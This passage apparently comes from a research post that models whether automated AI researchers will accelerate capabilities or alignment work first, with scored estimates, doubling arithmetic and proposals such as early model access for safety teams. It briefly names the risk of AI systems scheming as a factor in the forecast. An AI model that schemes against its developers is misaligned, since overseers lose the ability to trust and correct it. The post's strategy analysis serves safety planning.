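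Two of the author's scores show why either capabilities or safety could speed up first. The five capabilities areas average 7.5 out of 10 for clear feedback, while the five safety areas average 3.4. Safety averages 8.1 for how much extra labor can help without more computing power, while capabilities average 4.5. The author gives both factors the same weight, so the forecast that capabilities will speed up first also depends on the remaining factors, including companies' financial incentives and the risk of scheming.

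In the base case, suppose the alignment surge starts six months after the capabilities surge. Halfway through the year, the capabilities stock has doubled 3.5 times and the alignment stock has grown by 0.14 of a doubling. By the end of the year, alignment has reached 3.5 doublings and capabilities 4.4. The late start therefore reduces alignment's logarithmic gain for the year by about a fifth, or by about half with an exponent of 1.

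If a dangerous system arrives halfway through the year, however, alignment research has made at most 3% of its planned progress under any of the smooth curves. It also would not have reached a known threshold above 5,500 researcher-years. Developers should therefore try to avoid a long gap whichever curve they believe in. A wait that begins before AARs can do alignment research won't close the gap, so limiting capabilities research until AARs can do this work would help more.

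A shortage of chips for capabilities research could produce the safer order. The hundredfold surge in capabilities labor might then have the effect of only a twofold surge, and the capabilities stock would grow by half a doubling. Alignment work that needs few chips could still gain 4.4 doublings if AARs can do it.

Developers can also influence the order. The author suggests letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before capabilities researchers do, and reserving a fixed share of computing power for automated safety work. Outside researchers could turn more safety problems into scored tasks, write detailed project proposals for agents, and publish failed experiments as training data. Some of these tools might speed up capabilities too. In the base case, a tool that makes both surges 1% more productive adds 0.014 doublings to each stock, so it gives alignment no advantage.

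Capabilities research also has fuzzy tasks, which could delay the most dangerous systems. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) models two kinds of research judgment: whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, and whether the metric reflects anything of real value. The model predicts AI that outperforms top experts across the board in June 2027 if AI's judgment about metrics improves as fast as its judgment about scale, and in February 2029 if its judgment about metrics improves slowly.

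Those 20 extra months would be valuable if AARs could use them for alignment research. But alignment depends at least as heavily on judging what a metric means, so the same weakness might leave that work to people. In the base case, human researchers working at their normal pace would add about 1,700 researcher-years in 20 months, as much as AARs would add in six days of the surge.
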